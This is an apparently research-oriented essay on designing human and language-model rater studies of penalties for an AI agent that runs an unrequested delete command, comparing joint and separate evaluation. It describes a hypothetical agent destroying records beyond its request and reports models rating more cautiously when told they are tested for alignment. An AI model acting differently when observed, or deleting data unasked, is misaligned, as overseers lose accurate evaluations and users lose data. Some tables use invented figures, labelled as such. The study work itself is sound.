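Joint raters who read that the researchers expect closer ratings have a gap of 2.6 points between their ratings, and those who read the opposite hint have a gap of 3.2. The effect of rating jointly rather than separately is therefore between 1.4 points (2.6 − 1.2) and 2.4 points (3.2 − 0.8). The table adds invented results for strong hints, which ask raters for a favour. Both kinds of hint shift the separate ratings by about the average amounts that de Quidt and colleagues found.

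| Hints | Separate gap | Joint gap | Effect of mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Weak | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Strong | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | −0.1 to 3.5 |

Demand in the original study can't explain the effect of mode if it was no stronger than the weak hints, but it could explain the whole effect if raters felt as much pressure as they would from a direct request for a favour. De Quidt and colleagues believe that weak hints are strong enough for most studies. In one of their own experiments, a small payment raised effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints and by between 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones, so their conclusion that payment increased effort held with both.

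Sampling error widens these ranges. With 100 raters in every group and the same spread of ratings as before, the range for weak hints would grow from 1.4–2.4 points to about 0.9–2.9. Testing the weak hints alone would take six extra groups, or 600 raters. It would be cheaper to have the same raters repeat the task at the end of the study with a hint added. De Quidt and colleagues got similar estimates this way.

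The method fails if too many raters defy the hints, although the 5% who did so in the earlier experiment made almost no difference. A more serious problem for joint evaluation is that the transcripts may already give a strong hint. De Quidt and colleagues represent a participant's belief about the researchers' wishes as a number from −1 to 1. Here, −1 would mean certainty that the researchers want a small gap, and 1 certainty that they want a large one. Suppose a rater infers from the transcripts that they want a large gap, and trusts this inference to degree p (from 0 to 1). The rater then reads an explicit hint that they want a small gap, and trusts it to degree q. In their model, the resulting belief is

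(p − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the belief is about 0.26, so the rater still thinks the researchers want a large gap. The hint has reduced the distortion without reversing it, so the lower limit will be too high. If q is 0.8, the belief is about −0.38, so the distortion is reversed and the limit is valid. Raters may respond little to weak hints because they were already confident about what the researchers wanted, so a small response is not reassuring on its own. This is a good reason to use strong hints in joint evaluation, even though they give wide ranges.

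The scale ceiling can also make a range look too narrow. In the example, a hint to rate the outputs further apart can work only by raising the joint score of the small loss.

### Asking raters what they thought the study was about

After the last rating, the experimenter can ask raters what they thought the researchers wanted to find. An open question should come before any list of answers, because a list may suggest a purpose they hadn't thought of. When Mummolo and Peterson offered six or seven hypotheses, 33% of respondents who had received no hint chose the right one. The proportion would probably be much higher in joint evaluation of the delete transcripts.

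A rater who correctly guesses what the study is about wasn't necessarily influenced by it. Comparing the gap among raters who guessed correctly with the gap among those who didn't can't establish influence either, because raters guess after giving their ratings, and the ratings may have led to the guess. A rater who has just given two transcripts very different scores may infer that the study was about the difference between them.

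Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by using people's guesses about one experiment's hypothesis to predict their behaviour in the next experiment. The effect was 6 percentage points larger among people who had guessed correctly, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even if demand effects caused all of it, they would have raised the average effect only from about 18 to 21 points. For the delete transcripts, this approach would mean asking raters about the purpose of an earlier, unrelated task, which might encourage them to look for a purpose in the next one.

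Knowing which answer a rater thought the researchers wanted is more useful than knowing that the rater identified the number of records as the study's subject. If half the raters thought the researchers wanted a larger penalty for the larger loss and half thought they wanted equal penalties, demand effects could cancel out in the average gap but still affect most individual scores.

### Cues that a language model is taking a test

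Language models can also answer differently when a prompt reveals its purpose. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost as either high or low, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. It rated each combination ten times with the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments across all models.

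The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). The average fell for all 20 models, by between 5.41 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 26.77 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). With the sentence included, almost all of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's scores were zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models, and civilian casualties had the largest effect on the other three. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models, mainly because other considerations mattered less, not because the models had generally become more sensitive to harm. Because the sentence compressed scores towards zero, Chupilkin also measured each effect relative to the spread of scores. On that measure, the effect of civilian casualties was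 0.81 standard deviations without the sentence and 0.88 with it, a change that could be due to chance. The effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79, and the effect of military casualties from 0.33 to 0.12.

If a prompt for rating the delete transcripts mentions a safety test, the model may similarly give both versions lower scores, and it may also weigh the loss differently. The lower scores could leave so little room at the bottom of the scale that the gap between them shrinks, even if the number of records matters as much as before. Chupilkin's results don't show how likely this is, because the models chose an action instead of rating someone else's. Casualties were also only "high" or "low", so the results don't show how scores respond to a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

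Chupilkin recommends that researchers vary whether they disclose the purpose of an evaluation and report the results of each version. For the delete transcripts, researchers would run the same prompts with and without a sentence about testing, and compare the gaps as well as the average scores. The version without that sentence should use the developer's ordinary rating instructions. Removing words such as "test" and "alignment" may not be enough in joint evaluation, because two long transcripts that differ in a single number already look like a test. Filler pairs and pairs with several differences are therefore worth using with models too. Explicit hints are harder to interpret, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat the researchers' stated expectations as an order.

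## What each pattern of results does and does not show

Penalties can be flat or graded in each mode, which gives four possible patterns. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as flat, because a small study can miss a real difference. One possible standard is a ratio of 1.5 or less between the penalties for the large and small losses, since in the earlier choice between two risky repairs, training favoured the safer repair only above that ratio. In the invented example, separate raters took off 3 and 4 points, a ratio of about 1.3, which is flat by this standard. Joint raters took off 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5, which is graded. To call a result flat, the experimenter also needs the confidence interval for the ratio to be entirely below 1.5.

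| Pattern | Best explanation | Strongest rival | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat alone, graded together | Raters care about the size of the loss but can't judge it from one transcript | The comparison makes the count seem more important than it is | Tell separate raters the range of past losses |
| Flat in both | Raters penalise the command and ignore the loss | A scale ceiling, inattention or a refusal to count luck hides their concern about the loss | Use a foreseeable harm, test recall and offer a forced choice with an "equally bad" option |
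| Graded alone, flat together | Separate raters infer carelessness from the bad outcome | Joint raters don't want to seem to play down the smaller loss | Compare raters who scored the small loss first with those who scored the large loss first |
| Graded in both | Raters think a larger loss deserves a larger penalty | Raters think the agent behaved worse when it destroyed more | Vary the wrongness of the conduct as well as the size of the loss |

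### Flat alone, graded together

If penalties rise with the number of records in joint evaluation but are flat in separate evaluation, the most likely reason is low evaluability, meaning that separate raters can't tell whether the number is large. Students in the exam experiment also gave nearly flat ratings when they didn't know the range of scores. Flat penalties in separate evaluation are therefore weak evidence on their own that raters are punishing the act regardless of the harm.

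If penalties in separate evaluation are flat, meaning they don't vary with the size of the loss, that is weak evidence that raters penalise only the command. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an experimenter initially thinks raters are equally likely to penalise only the command or to care about the loss as well. Suppose also that penalties would be flat 95% of the time if raters penalise only the command, and 80% of the time if they care about the loss but struggle to judge it. A flat result would then raise the probability that raters penalise only the command from 50% to 54%.

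The main rival explanation is that joint evaluation created the difference, either by drawing too much attention to the count or by hinting that it should matter. Telling separate raters the range of past losses helps to test this. If their penalties stay flat, the comparison itself probably had some effect. Giving raters opposite hints about whether the count should matter can then show how much of that effect could come from raters responding as they think they are expected to.

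If separate raters had already given the large loss the lowest possible score, and joint raters differed only in rating the small loss more leniently, the scale's lower limit may be part of the reason separate raters scored the two losses about the same.

### Flat in both modes

Flat penalties in both modes are better evidence that raters ignore the size of the loss, because joint raters could see it and still didn't use it. But researchers first have to rule out three other explanations.

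The scale may have been unable to record a difference. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a human evaluation in which reviewers saw AI responses side by side and rated the safety of each from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). On such a scale, a reviewer could give both deletions a 0 while considering one far worse. A forced choice with an "equally bad" option would reveal that opinion.

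Raters may also have missed the count, which a recall question can check. Or they may have noticed it and decided that an agent shouldn't get a heavier penalty for bad luck. In the lucky-harm design both agents ran the same risk, so a rater who cares only about foreseeable harm would penalize them equally. The experimenter can exclude the bad-luck explanation by using the foreseeable-harm design.

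With these checks in place, raters who care about the loss might produce flat penalties in both modes only 10% of the time, compared with 80% for raters who penalise only the command. Flat penalties in both modes would then raise the probability that raters penalise only the command from 50% to 89%. Without the checks, raters who care about the loss might produce flat penalties 50% of the time, and the probability would rise only to 62%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the checks matter more than extra raters.

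A study's conclusion applies only to the kind of fault it tested. Rottman and Young (2019) propose a "mere-trace hypothesis" that people judge purity violations, such as disgusting or taboo acts, by whether they occurred, with little regard to how much or how often, unlike most other violations. If that is right, raters might penalize an output with one obscene remark as much as one with ten, but still penalize the loss of 1,000 records more than the loss of 10.

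### Graded alone, flat together

The stories in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* produced three of the four patterns, depending on the question. People who judged one case blamed someone more when bad luck made the outcome worse, but people who judged both cases showed no significant difference, even though they could see the contrast more clearly. Punishment depended on the outcome in both modes, although the effect was more than twice as large in separate evaluation. Ratings of wrongness stayed about the same whatever the outcome.

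The best explanation, suggested by the earlier experiments on moral luck, is that raters who see only one case use its outcome to guess how careless the agent was. Researchers can test this by asking raters how likely a large loss had seemed.

*Reluctance to Downplay*, by Amanda Geiser, Ike Silver and Deborah Small, offers a rival explanation based on seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. People readily condemned a serious transgression more than a minor one when they judged the minor one first. When they judged the serious one first, they distinguished less between the two and often condemned both equally. The researchers argue that people avoid calling something less bad because it can look like playing it down, which might reflect badly on them. The asymmetry was larger for judgments that indicated something about moral character. An earlier poster on the same work, *Reluctance to Downplay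 Harm* (2022), uses harming three people rather than two as an example of a difference that ought to matter.

Everyone in Kneer and Machery's joint experiment rated the mother of the drowned child first. Some participants may therefore have given the other mother the same rating because they were reluctant to go lower, not because they thought luck was irrelevant. However, *Reluctance to Downplay* describes this effect for acts that differ in severity, and the two mothers behaved identically, so it may not apply here.

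With the delete transcripts, the experimenter can compare the two scoring orders to check whether equal scores reflect reluctance or a principled objection to counting luck. Suppose raters who score the 1,000-record version first give both versions a 2, while raters who score the 10-record version first give it a 4 and the 1,000-record version a 2. Reluctance then better explains the first group's equal scores, because a principled objection would not depend on the order. If each group scores the two versions equally, the principled objection is more plausible.

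Penalties can also be flat in both modes because of low evaluability in separate evaluation and reluctance to play down a harm in joint evaluation. Separate raters can't tell that 1,000 records is a large loss, and joint raters who start with that loss don't want to treat the loss of 10 as minor. Both groups may still care how many records the agent destroyed.

### Graded in both modes

If penalties rise with the size of the loss in both joint and separate evaluation, raters are responding to that size, and neither low evaluability nor the scale has completely hidden the response. Demand effects are a less likely explanation, because raters in separate evaluation saw nothing to suggest the study was about the number of records.

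In the foreseeable-harm design, the agent that destroys more has also made a worse decision, so raters may still be responding to its conduct. The lucky-harm design avoids this problem in joint evaluation, where raters can see that the agents had the same information. Joint penalties that rise with the size of the loss in that design are the strongest sign that raters are penalizing the loss itself, provided the experimenter has ruled out demand effects.

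Raters may count the loss against the agent for reasons unrelated to preventing another. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, researchers instructed some participants to share the pain of someone harmed by accident. Those participants wanted more punishment for the person who had caused the harm, but didn't consider the act more wrong. A rater who imagines 1,000 customers losing their order histories may likewise give the agent a lower score out of sympathy.

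### Why a graded penalty can still be retributive

Many retributive theories count harm towards what an offender deserves, but the narrow sense of "retributive" used so far leaves them out. Someone who holds such a theory could penalize the 1,000-record deletion far more heavily than the 10-record deletion without caring whether the penalty prevents anything.

Ordinary people also seem to connect harm with desert. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) gave 117 students short descriptions of two theories of punishment, just deserts (giving offenders what they deserve for a past wrong) and deterrence (discouraging future offences). When the students sorted facts about a crime by the theory they were relevant to, 76% assigned the magnitude of the harm to just deserts and 16% to deterrence. Sunstein and colleagues call the public's moral intuitions "firmly retributive",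 and also write that people want more punishment when an act is more outrageous and when it causes more severe harm.

A flat penalty need not be retributive. Carlsmith and colleagues write that the size of the harm matters relatively little in deterrence theory, because the penalty is set at whatever level will prevent the offence. The earlier arguments for a stiff flat penalty and for a graded one were both about prevention, so the aim of prevention can produce either pattern.

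| Rater's reason | Can lead to flat penalties | Can lead to graded penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Yes, if only the conduct counts | Yes, if harm adds to what the agent deserves |
| Prevention | Yes, if the aim is to stop the act altogether | Yes, if the aim is to make large losses rarer than small ones |

Joint versus separate evaluation therefore measures whether penalties respond to harm. To find out why they do, the experimenter has to vary something else.

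### Crossing harm with wrongness

The experiments by Carlsmith and colleagues are a good model. To test whether people punish mainly for just deserts or for deterrence, the researchers varied facts that should matter under one theory but not the other, and measured which facts changed the punishment. They didn't think asking people would settle the question, because people tend to agree with every justification for punishment and may not know their own reasons.

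In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read one case, so this was separate evaluation. To change what the offender deserved, the researchers varied either the crime (embezzling or illegally dumping toxic waste) or the motive for embezzling (helping underpaid overseas workers, or paying for gambling and a lavish lifestyle). To change the need for deterrence, they varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. Students then rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 1 to 7.

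| Need for deterrence | Offender deserves less | Offender deserves more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| High | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The desert factors raised the average rating by about 1.3 points and the deterrence factors by about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Motive affected ratings even when the crime was the same. The sympathetic embezzler's average rating was 3.7, and the selfish one's was 4.5.

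A second experiment, with 329 students, combined the factors to make them stronger. Students still didn't use the facts relevant to deterrence when choosing a punishment, although they noticed them, rating the difficulty of detection at 5.6 in one condition and 2.8 in the other. The researchers also asked 96 of the students to choose again, once with just deserts in mind and once with deterrence in mind. The average punishment barely changed when they thought about just deserts (3.7, compared with 3.8 originally), but rose to 4.8 when they thought about deterrence, whatever the details of the case.

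People's stated aims were a poor guide to the sentences they chose. In a third experiment, 351 students said they supported both theories and wanted a company to spend more on preventing future crimes than on catching the embezzler. The sentences they chose still depended on the embezzler's motive and not on how hard the crime was to detect. Answers to a question such as "Why did you mark this output down?" may be just as unreliable.

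All the participants in these experiments were students at one university, and the offenders were people who had intended to commit a crime. Copying the design exactly would also be a problem for the delete transcripts, because Carlsmith and colleagues counted harm and bad motives together as reasons why an offender deserves more punishment, so their results can't show which of the two matters more. Alter, Kernochan and Darley (2007) came closer to that comparison in *Transgression Wrongfulness Outweighs its Harmfulness as a Determinant of Sentence Severity*. They asked 116 students to rate how harmful and how wrongful a series of crimes were and to suggest sentences. The sentences followed the wrongfulness ratings more closely. But the researchers didn't vary harm and wrongfulness independently, so other differences between the crimes could have contributed.

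The smallest addition to the delete study is a second kind of conduct. In one pair of transcripts, the agent runs the unrequested command after reading documentation that wrongly describes the records as temporary. In the other pair, it ignores a clear warning not to delete anything. Each pair has a 10-record and a 1,000-record version, and in all four the agent learns the count only after the deletion, so the larger loss doesn't make its decision worse. Invented penalties might look like this:

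| Conduct | 10 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relies on wrong documentation | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Agent ignores a warning | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The worse conduct adds 2.0 points to the penalty and the larger loss adds 0.6, so both matter. The penalties would be retributive in the narrow sense if the loss had added nothing, and consequence-tracking if only the loss had mattered.

The two differences may not have seemed equally large to raters, so it would be premature to conclude that conduct matters more than three times as much as harm. Carlsmith and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their two sets of factors were about equally strong. For the delete transcripts, raters could score the size of the loss and the wrongness of the conduct, each from 1 to 7. Suppose the larger loss raises the size score by 1 point and the worse conduct raises the wrongness score by 3 points.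 The penalty then rises by nearly the same amount for each point of perceived loss (0.6 points) as for each point of perceived wrongness (about 0.67). This check is especially important in separate evaluation, where raters may not realise that 1,000 records is a large loss.

Varying harm and wrongness independently still can't distinguish a rater who thinks harm makes the agent deserve a larger penalty from one who wants to prevent large losses. To tell them apart, a study must also vary something relevant only to prevention, such as how often routine monitoring catches such deletions or how likely the agent is to repeat them. Research on human offenders suggests that such facts may have little effect. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reports two experiments in which sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but not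 with the likelihood of reoffending. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman, 2000) reports that substantial majorities rejected policies that set higher penalties for conduct that is harder to detect. Raters may think differently about software, since developers can retrain an agent and expect its behaviour to change.

### Which mode deserves trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither mode is reliable, so when the two disagree, the joint ratings aren't necessarily right just because those raters had more information. People evaluating separately may overlook something important because they can't judge it, while people evaluating jointly may give too much weight to something unimportant because it is easy to compare.

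The CD player experiment illustrates the second risk. People who saw both players paid more for the one with less distortion, but Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) points out that most of them couldn't know whether they would hear the difference. The same post describes an example from Sunstein's article in which one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor crime, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People rated the second candidate more favourably in separate evaluation but preferred the first in joint evaluation. Whether the comparison improved their judgment is less clear in this case, because it depends on how much a conviction should matter.

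Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) accepts that comparisons can mislead. For example, a dictionary with more entries may be less useful most of the time because it is less portable and slower to search. The blogger would still choose to have full information and try to work out what matters, but admits that this preference may be a bias.

Hsee defends separate evaluation on the grounds that buyers usually live with only one option. This defence also applies to features of AI outputs such as tone. If raters prefer one tone to another only when they see both, training on that preference may not make users any happier. The defence is weaker when the options differ in harm, for AI users as for Hsee's buyers.

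Raters who see outputs side by side can also misjudge harm. Suppose one agent deletes the records of 10 active customers and another deletes 1,000 expired trial accounts. The counts are easy to compare, so raters may penalize the second agent more, although the first may have done more damage. Asking for an absolute score does not prevent comparison either. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reviewers gave each response its own safety rating, but they could see the other responses.

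Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit either mode. In separate evaluation, they can emphasise a strength that buyers can easily judge and describe a weakness in terms that buyers can't. An agent's closing message could have the same effect without any intention to deceive. "All 42 tests pass; 1,000 rows removed" gives the rater an obvious success and a number that is hard to interpret. If such messages get higher ratings, training will make them more common. In joint evaluation, the choice of the second transcript can skew the ratings.

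Sunstein argues that the right mode of evaluation depends on the goal. He thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, though separate evaluation can stop some features from getting too much weight. "Global" evaluation, which covers a much wider set of options, could be better than either but is often infeasible.

*Bounded Evaluation* (Coglianese, 2002) raises a different objection to relying on comparisons. It replies to Sunstein and colleagues, who criticised US law for allowing a penalty of up to $25,000 for illegally importing exotic birds but only $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety rules. Coglianese argues that penalties can look inconsistent when compared and still each serve their own purpose sensibly. People who compare penalties also tend to focus on one dimension and overlook others. Equal penalties for deleting 10 and 1,000 records may likewise look wrong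 side by side, but they could still work if they stop the agent from running unrequested delete commands at all. A developer could test this only by training an agent with those penalties and counting how often it still runs such commands.

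## When the raters are language models

Developers often use language models as raters, and an experimenter can control a model's comparisons more exactly than a person's. A person who has scored 50 transcripts remembers some of them, so purely separate evaluation requires a new person for every score. A model that receives each transcript in a new prompt has no record of the others, so the same model can rate all of them separately.

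### Three ways to arrange the prompts

In separate evaluation, each prompt contains one transcript. In joint evaluation, one prompt contains both delete transcripts, and the model scores each of them or picks the worse one. In an intermediate arrangement, the model scores one transcript at a time, but each new prompt includes the earlier transcripts and the scores it gave them. This is like the person who rates one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday, except that the model has the full text of the first transcript when it scores the second.

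A model rates a transcript in isolation only if the prompt contains no other cases to compare it with. Example cases in the rating instructions break that isolation, and so does sending several transcripts in one prompt to save money. A new prompt removes the other version of the transcript, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training about typical data losses, just as a person keeps their general knowledge.

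### How much comparison changed the ratings

The best evidence on how much the arrangement matters is still the study of money by Marks and Vollberg. They began with separate evaluation, asking nine models how they would feel about 20 gains and 20 losses between £0.20 and £12. Each model did the task 30 times. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ

β is the strength of the rating for £1, and ρ has the same meaning as the proportionality exponent. Across the nine models, the exponents for gains and losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of losses had the lowest exponent and were about −30 whatever the amount.

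The limits of the rating scale don't explain these low exponents, at least for losses. The scale went down to −50, but the fitted curves put a £12 loss at about −35 or milder for every model. Training models to follow instructions may not explain the low exponents either, because Llama 3.1 405B had an exponent of about 0.07 without that training. The researchers call this result preliminary because it came from an earlier set of prompts.

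Only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano also did the task in the other two arrangements. Marks and Vollberg then repeated the comparison with a stock-trading task. The model read that a share had risen or fallen by 0.2% to 12%, and that it couldn't remember whether it owned the share. It then rated how it would feel if it found out that it did. The table gives the exponents for losses, since losses are closer to harm than gains.

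| Model and task | Alone | Earlier ratings in view | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, money | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, money | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

With gains included, the exponents in the share task were 0.26–0.43 when outputs were rated alone, 0.52–0.68 when they were rated with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98–0.99 when they were rated together. The order of the three conditions was the same for both models and both tasks.

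Results for the intermediate arrangement differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In some runs the ratings were nearly proportional to the amount, while in others they jumped to a high level for small amounts and then barely changed as the amount increased. Experimenters who use this arrangement should therefore report the exponent for each run as well as the average.

In the fitted curves, Kimi K2.5 rated a £0.20 loss at about −12 and a £12 loss at about −23 when it saw each alone, so a loss 60 times as large got a rating only twice as strong. When it rated them together, the small loss fell to about −1.5 and the large one reached the end of the scale. GPT-5 nano rated both losses more mildly in joint evaluation, with the small loss going from about −17 to −0.3 and the large one from about −35 to −18. If penalties for deleted records changed in the same way, joint evaluation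 would raise the exponent partly by reducing the penalties for small losses to almost zero.

Nearly flat ratings did not mean that the models could not use the amounts. In another task, GPT-5 nano chose between a gamble and a sure amount, with each choice in its own prompt. It took the gamble 99.9% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average, and 0.2% of the time when it was worth less. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always contains a comparison, so these results resemble the joint ratings more than the separate ones. Flat penalties in separate evaluation are therefore as weak a sign of indifference to the loss in models as in people.

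The study measured models' reported feelings about small sums of money, and it compared the two modes in only two models. A judge grading another system's work must also apply a rubric, read a long transcript, and penalise an unrequested command as well as a loss. Any of these differences could change the exponent.

### Filling the scale

A model given a whole list of amounts may spread its ratings across the available scale. The joint prompt in the money task listed all 40 gains and losses, with instructions to return a numbered list of ratings and to "treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario". The ratings still became almost proportional.

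Kimi K2.5 seems to have spread its joint ratings this way. It put the largest loss on the list, £12, at the end of the scale and gave the smaller losses roughly proportional shares of the 50 points. In the share task, it also put a 12% fall at the end of the scale. A model that followed this rule would have an exponent of exactly 1 for any list, whether the largest loss was £12 or £12 million.

GPT-5 nano's joint ratings did not fill the scale, but the exponent would also be 1 if the model had copied the amounts into its answers, scoring a £12 loss as −12. Marks and Vollberg checked for copied amounts and several other faults. They flagged more than a negligible number of answers in only one set, GPT-5 nano's joint ratings in the money task. Removing the flagged answers from every set did not change their conclusions.

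They offer two reasons to think that the scale and the list format are not the whole explanation. First, a scale with equal limits on both sides does not predict that isolated gains will get stronger ratings than equal losses, as they did for most models. Second, the exponents also rose when the model rated one amount at a time with its earlier ratings in view, so the list format can't be solely responsible. The second argument is sound but limited, because earlier prompts also reveal the range of amounts, and a model could spread its answers over that range. The researchers note that a well-known theory of human judgment predicts such spreading. The spreading need not be a fault peculiar to models, but it would make a high exponent poor evidence that a penalty reflects the seriousness of a loss.

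A two-item list would help test this because the experimenter can change the item shown next to a loss. In the invented ratings below, a model rates how bad each deletion is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Records deleted in the two transcripts | If each loss keeps its rating | If the model fills the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1,000 | 20 and 50 | 1 and 100 |
| 1,000 and 100,000 | 50 and 80 | 1 and 100 |

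If the model uses the whole scale, the exponent is 1 for both lists, but the rating for losing 1,000 records drops from 100 to 1. An experimenter who looked only at the exponents would miss this drop. A real model would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. The experimenter could also compare the two-item list with a list of 20 sizes. If the exponent is high only for the long list, the model is probably responding to the visible series of numbers, which a developer's ordinary ratings would not contain.

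A list of unevenly spaced losses tests whether the model spaces its ratings by rank rather than by amount. Suppose five transcripts show losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 records. If the ratings follow rank, the loss of 40 will score close to the loss of 1,000, since it is the second largest. If the ratings follow the amounts, it will score close to the loss of 10.

Half the amounts in Marks and Vollberg's list were £2 or below, so spacing the ratings evenly by rank would have put a £2 loss about halfway down the scale, at −25. The curve fitted to Kimi K2.5's joint ratings puts it at about −11, so rank alone does not explain those ratings. The model may still have spread its ratings across the scale in proportion to the amounts.

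### Which mode gives dependable answers

Research conflicts on whether model judges should score outputs alone or compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that comparison makes judges easier to distract. They recorded which of two chatbot responses each of four judge models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses, but in 9% when they scored each response alone.

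In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether a response had followed the formatting instructions. The responses in each pair followed them equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. Depending on the judge, isolated scores tied on 85–93% of pairs, while direct comparisons tied on only 2–7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

Isolated scores may owe some of this advantage to being coarse, since a judge that gives most responses the same score will miss relevant differences as well as irrelevant ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this coarseness in GPT-5's scores, which took only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. On 7,000 pairs of responses, its isolated scores tied about 60% of the time, compared with 3.9% for its direct comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, the isolated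 scores tied but reference labels ranked one response higher. Direct comparison agreed with the labels on 78.5% of these pairs, rising from 66.3% where the labels differed little to 94.1% where they differed a lot. Seeing both responses therefore let the model recover much of the information missing from its isolated scores.

Direct comparisons can also change from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair, and for one pair 56% did. The order of the responses varied at random, so position may explain some of the disagreement. When the models scored the responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average difference within a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan had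 chosen pairs of similarly good responses, so verdicts on clearly unequal outputs should be more stable.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reaches the most favourable conclusion about comparison, but for a different task. He wanted to know how reliably judge models rank whole AI systems over many prompts. Each judge may favour some systems more than other judges do, and adding prompts does nothing to remove such preferences. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, the highest possible reliability is

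variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

A value of 1 would mean that all judges ranked the systems the same way. The limit was between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of prompts for isolated scores from a panel of nine judges, and 0.986 for direct comparisons in both orders. The advantage of direct comparison is less certain than it looks, because the comparisons covered only 11 systems and the 95% interval starts at 0.934. Anand's nine judges also included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With six current models, the limits for isolated scores rose to between 0.80 and 0.93.

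Comparison also introduced an order bias, which isolated scores can't have. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second.

These findings are compatible because a judge model that compares two outputs nearly always picks a winner. If one output is slightly better, the comparison can reveal a difference that the isolated scores missed, as Landesberg found. If the outputs differ only in tone, the judge may choose by tone, as in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments. If they barely differ, the winner may change when the experimenter repeats the prompt. Anand's rankings combine verdicts on many prompts, so much of this instability averages out.

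Anand's measure also can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. If all judge models prefer assertive responses, they will agree with each other, so their reliability will be excellent even though they consistently rank assertive systems too high.

The two delete transcripts differ only in the number of records. Landesberg's results suggest that a direct comparison will reflect that number even if isolated scores don't. In the lucky-harm design, though, a developer may consider the number as irrelevant as tone. In either design, the model might judge the 1,000-record transcript worse simply because it has found a difference, so the choice alone doesn't show that it treats larger losses as deserving larger penalties.

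### The number of people harmed

A short search in October 2026 found no study from this year that varied only the number of people harmed and measured a model judge's penalties. The nearest work is an economics paper. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) gave six models a published survey about the value of cleaner water, and some of its tests checked whether the amount they would pay rose with the size of the improvement. The two newest models passed all of these tests that the researchers could score. Two older models failed the most basic one when the survey specified a household income of $75,000. This suggests that sensitivity to size can differ between generations of models, although paying for a benefit is a different task from penalizing a harm.

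Moral dilemmas often put two numbers of victims in the same prompt. In one example from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged it permissible to divert the trolley, and all gave the smaller number of deaths as a reason. The models could compare one death with five, so this resembles joint evaluation. It doesn't show whether a model would penalise an accident with five deaths more than an accident with one if it rated each in a separate conversation.

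Other studies vary the severity of the consequences rather than the number of victims. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the description spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 condemned acts more strongly when it rated them more harmful. But the stories described different acts, so the result doesn't separate the size of the harm from the wrongness of the conduct.

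### A protocol for a model judge

The design below uses six transcripts: the harmless baseline, a delete command that matches no records, deletions of 10, 100 and 1,000 records, and a control. The control is the 100-record transcript with a different database table name. Joint prompts use the three possible pairs of harm sizes, plus the 100-record transcript with its control.

| Condition | What each prompt contains | Prompts per model |
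|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | One transcript | 6 transcripts × 30 repeats = 180 |
| Scores with history | One transcript, plus earlier transcripts and scores | 30 random orders × 6 transcripts = 180 |
| Joint scores | Two transcripts, each to be scored | 4 pairs × 2 orders × 30 repeats = 240 |
| Joint choice | Two transcripts, with "equally bad" allowed | 4 pairs × 2 orders × 30 repeats = 240 |

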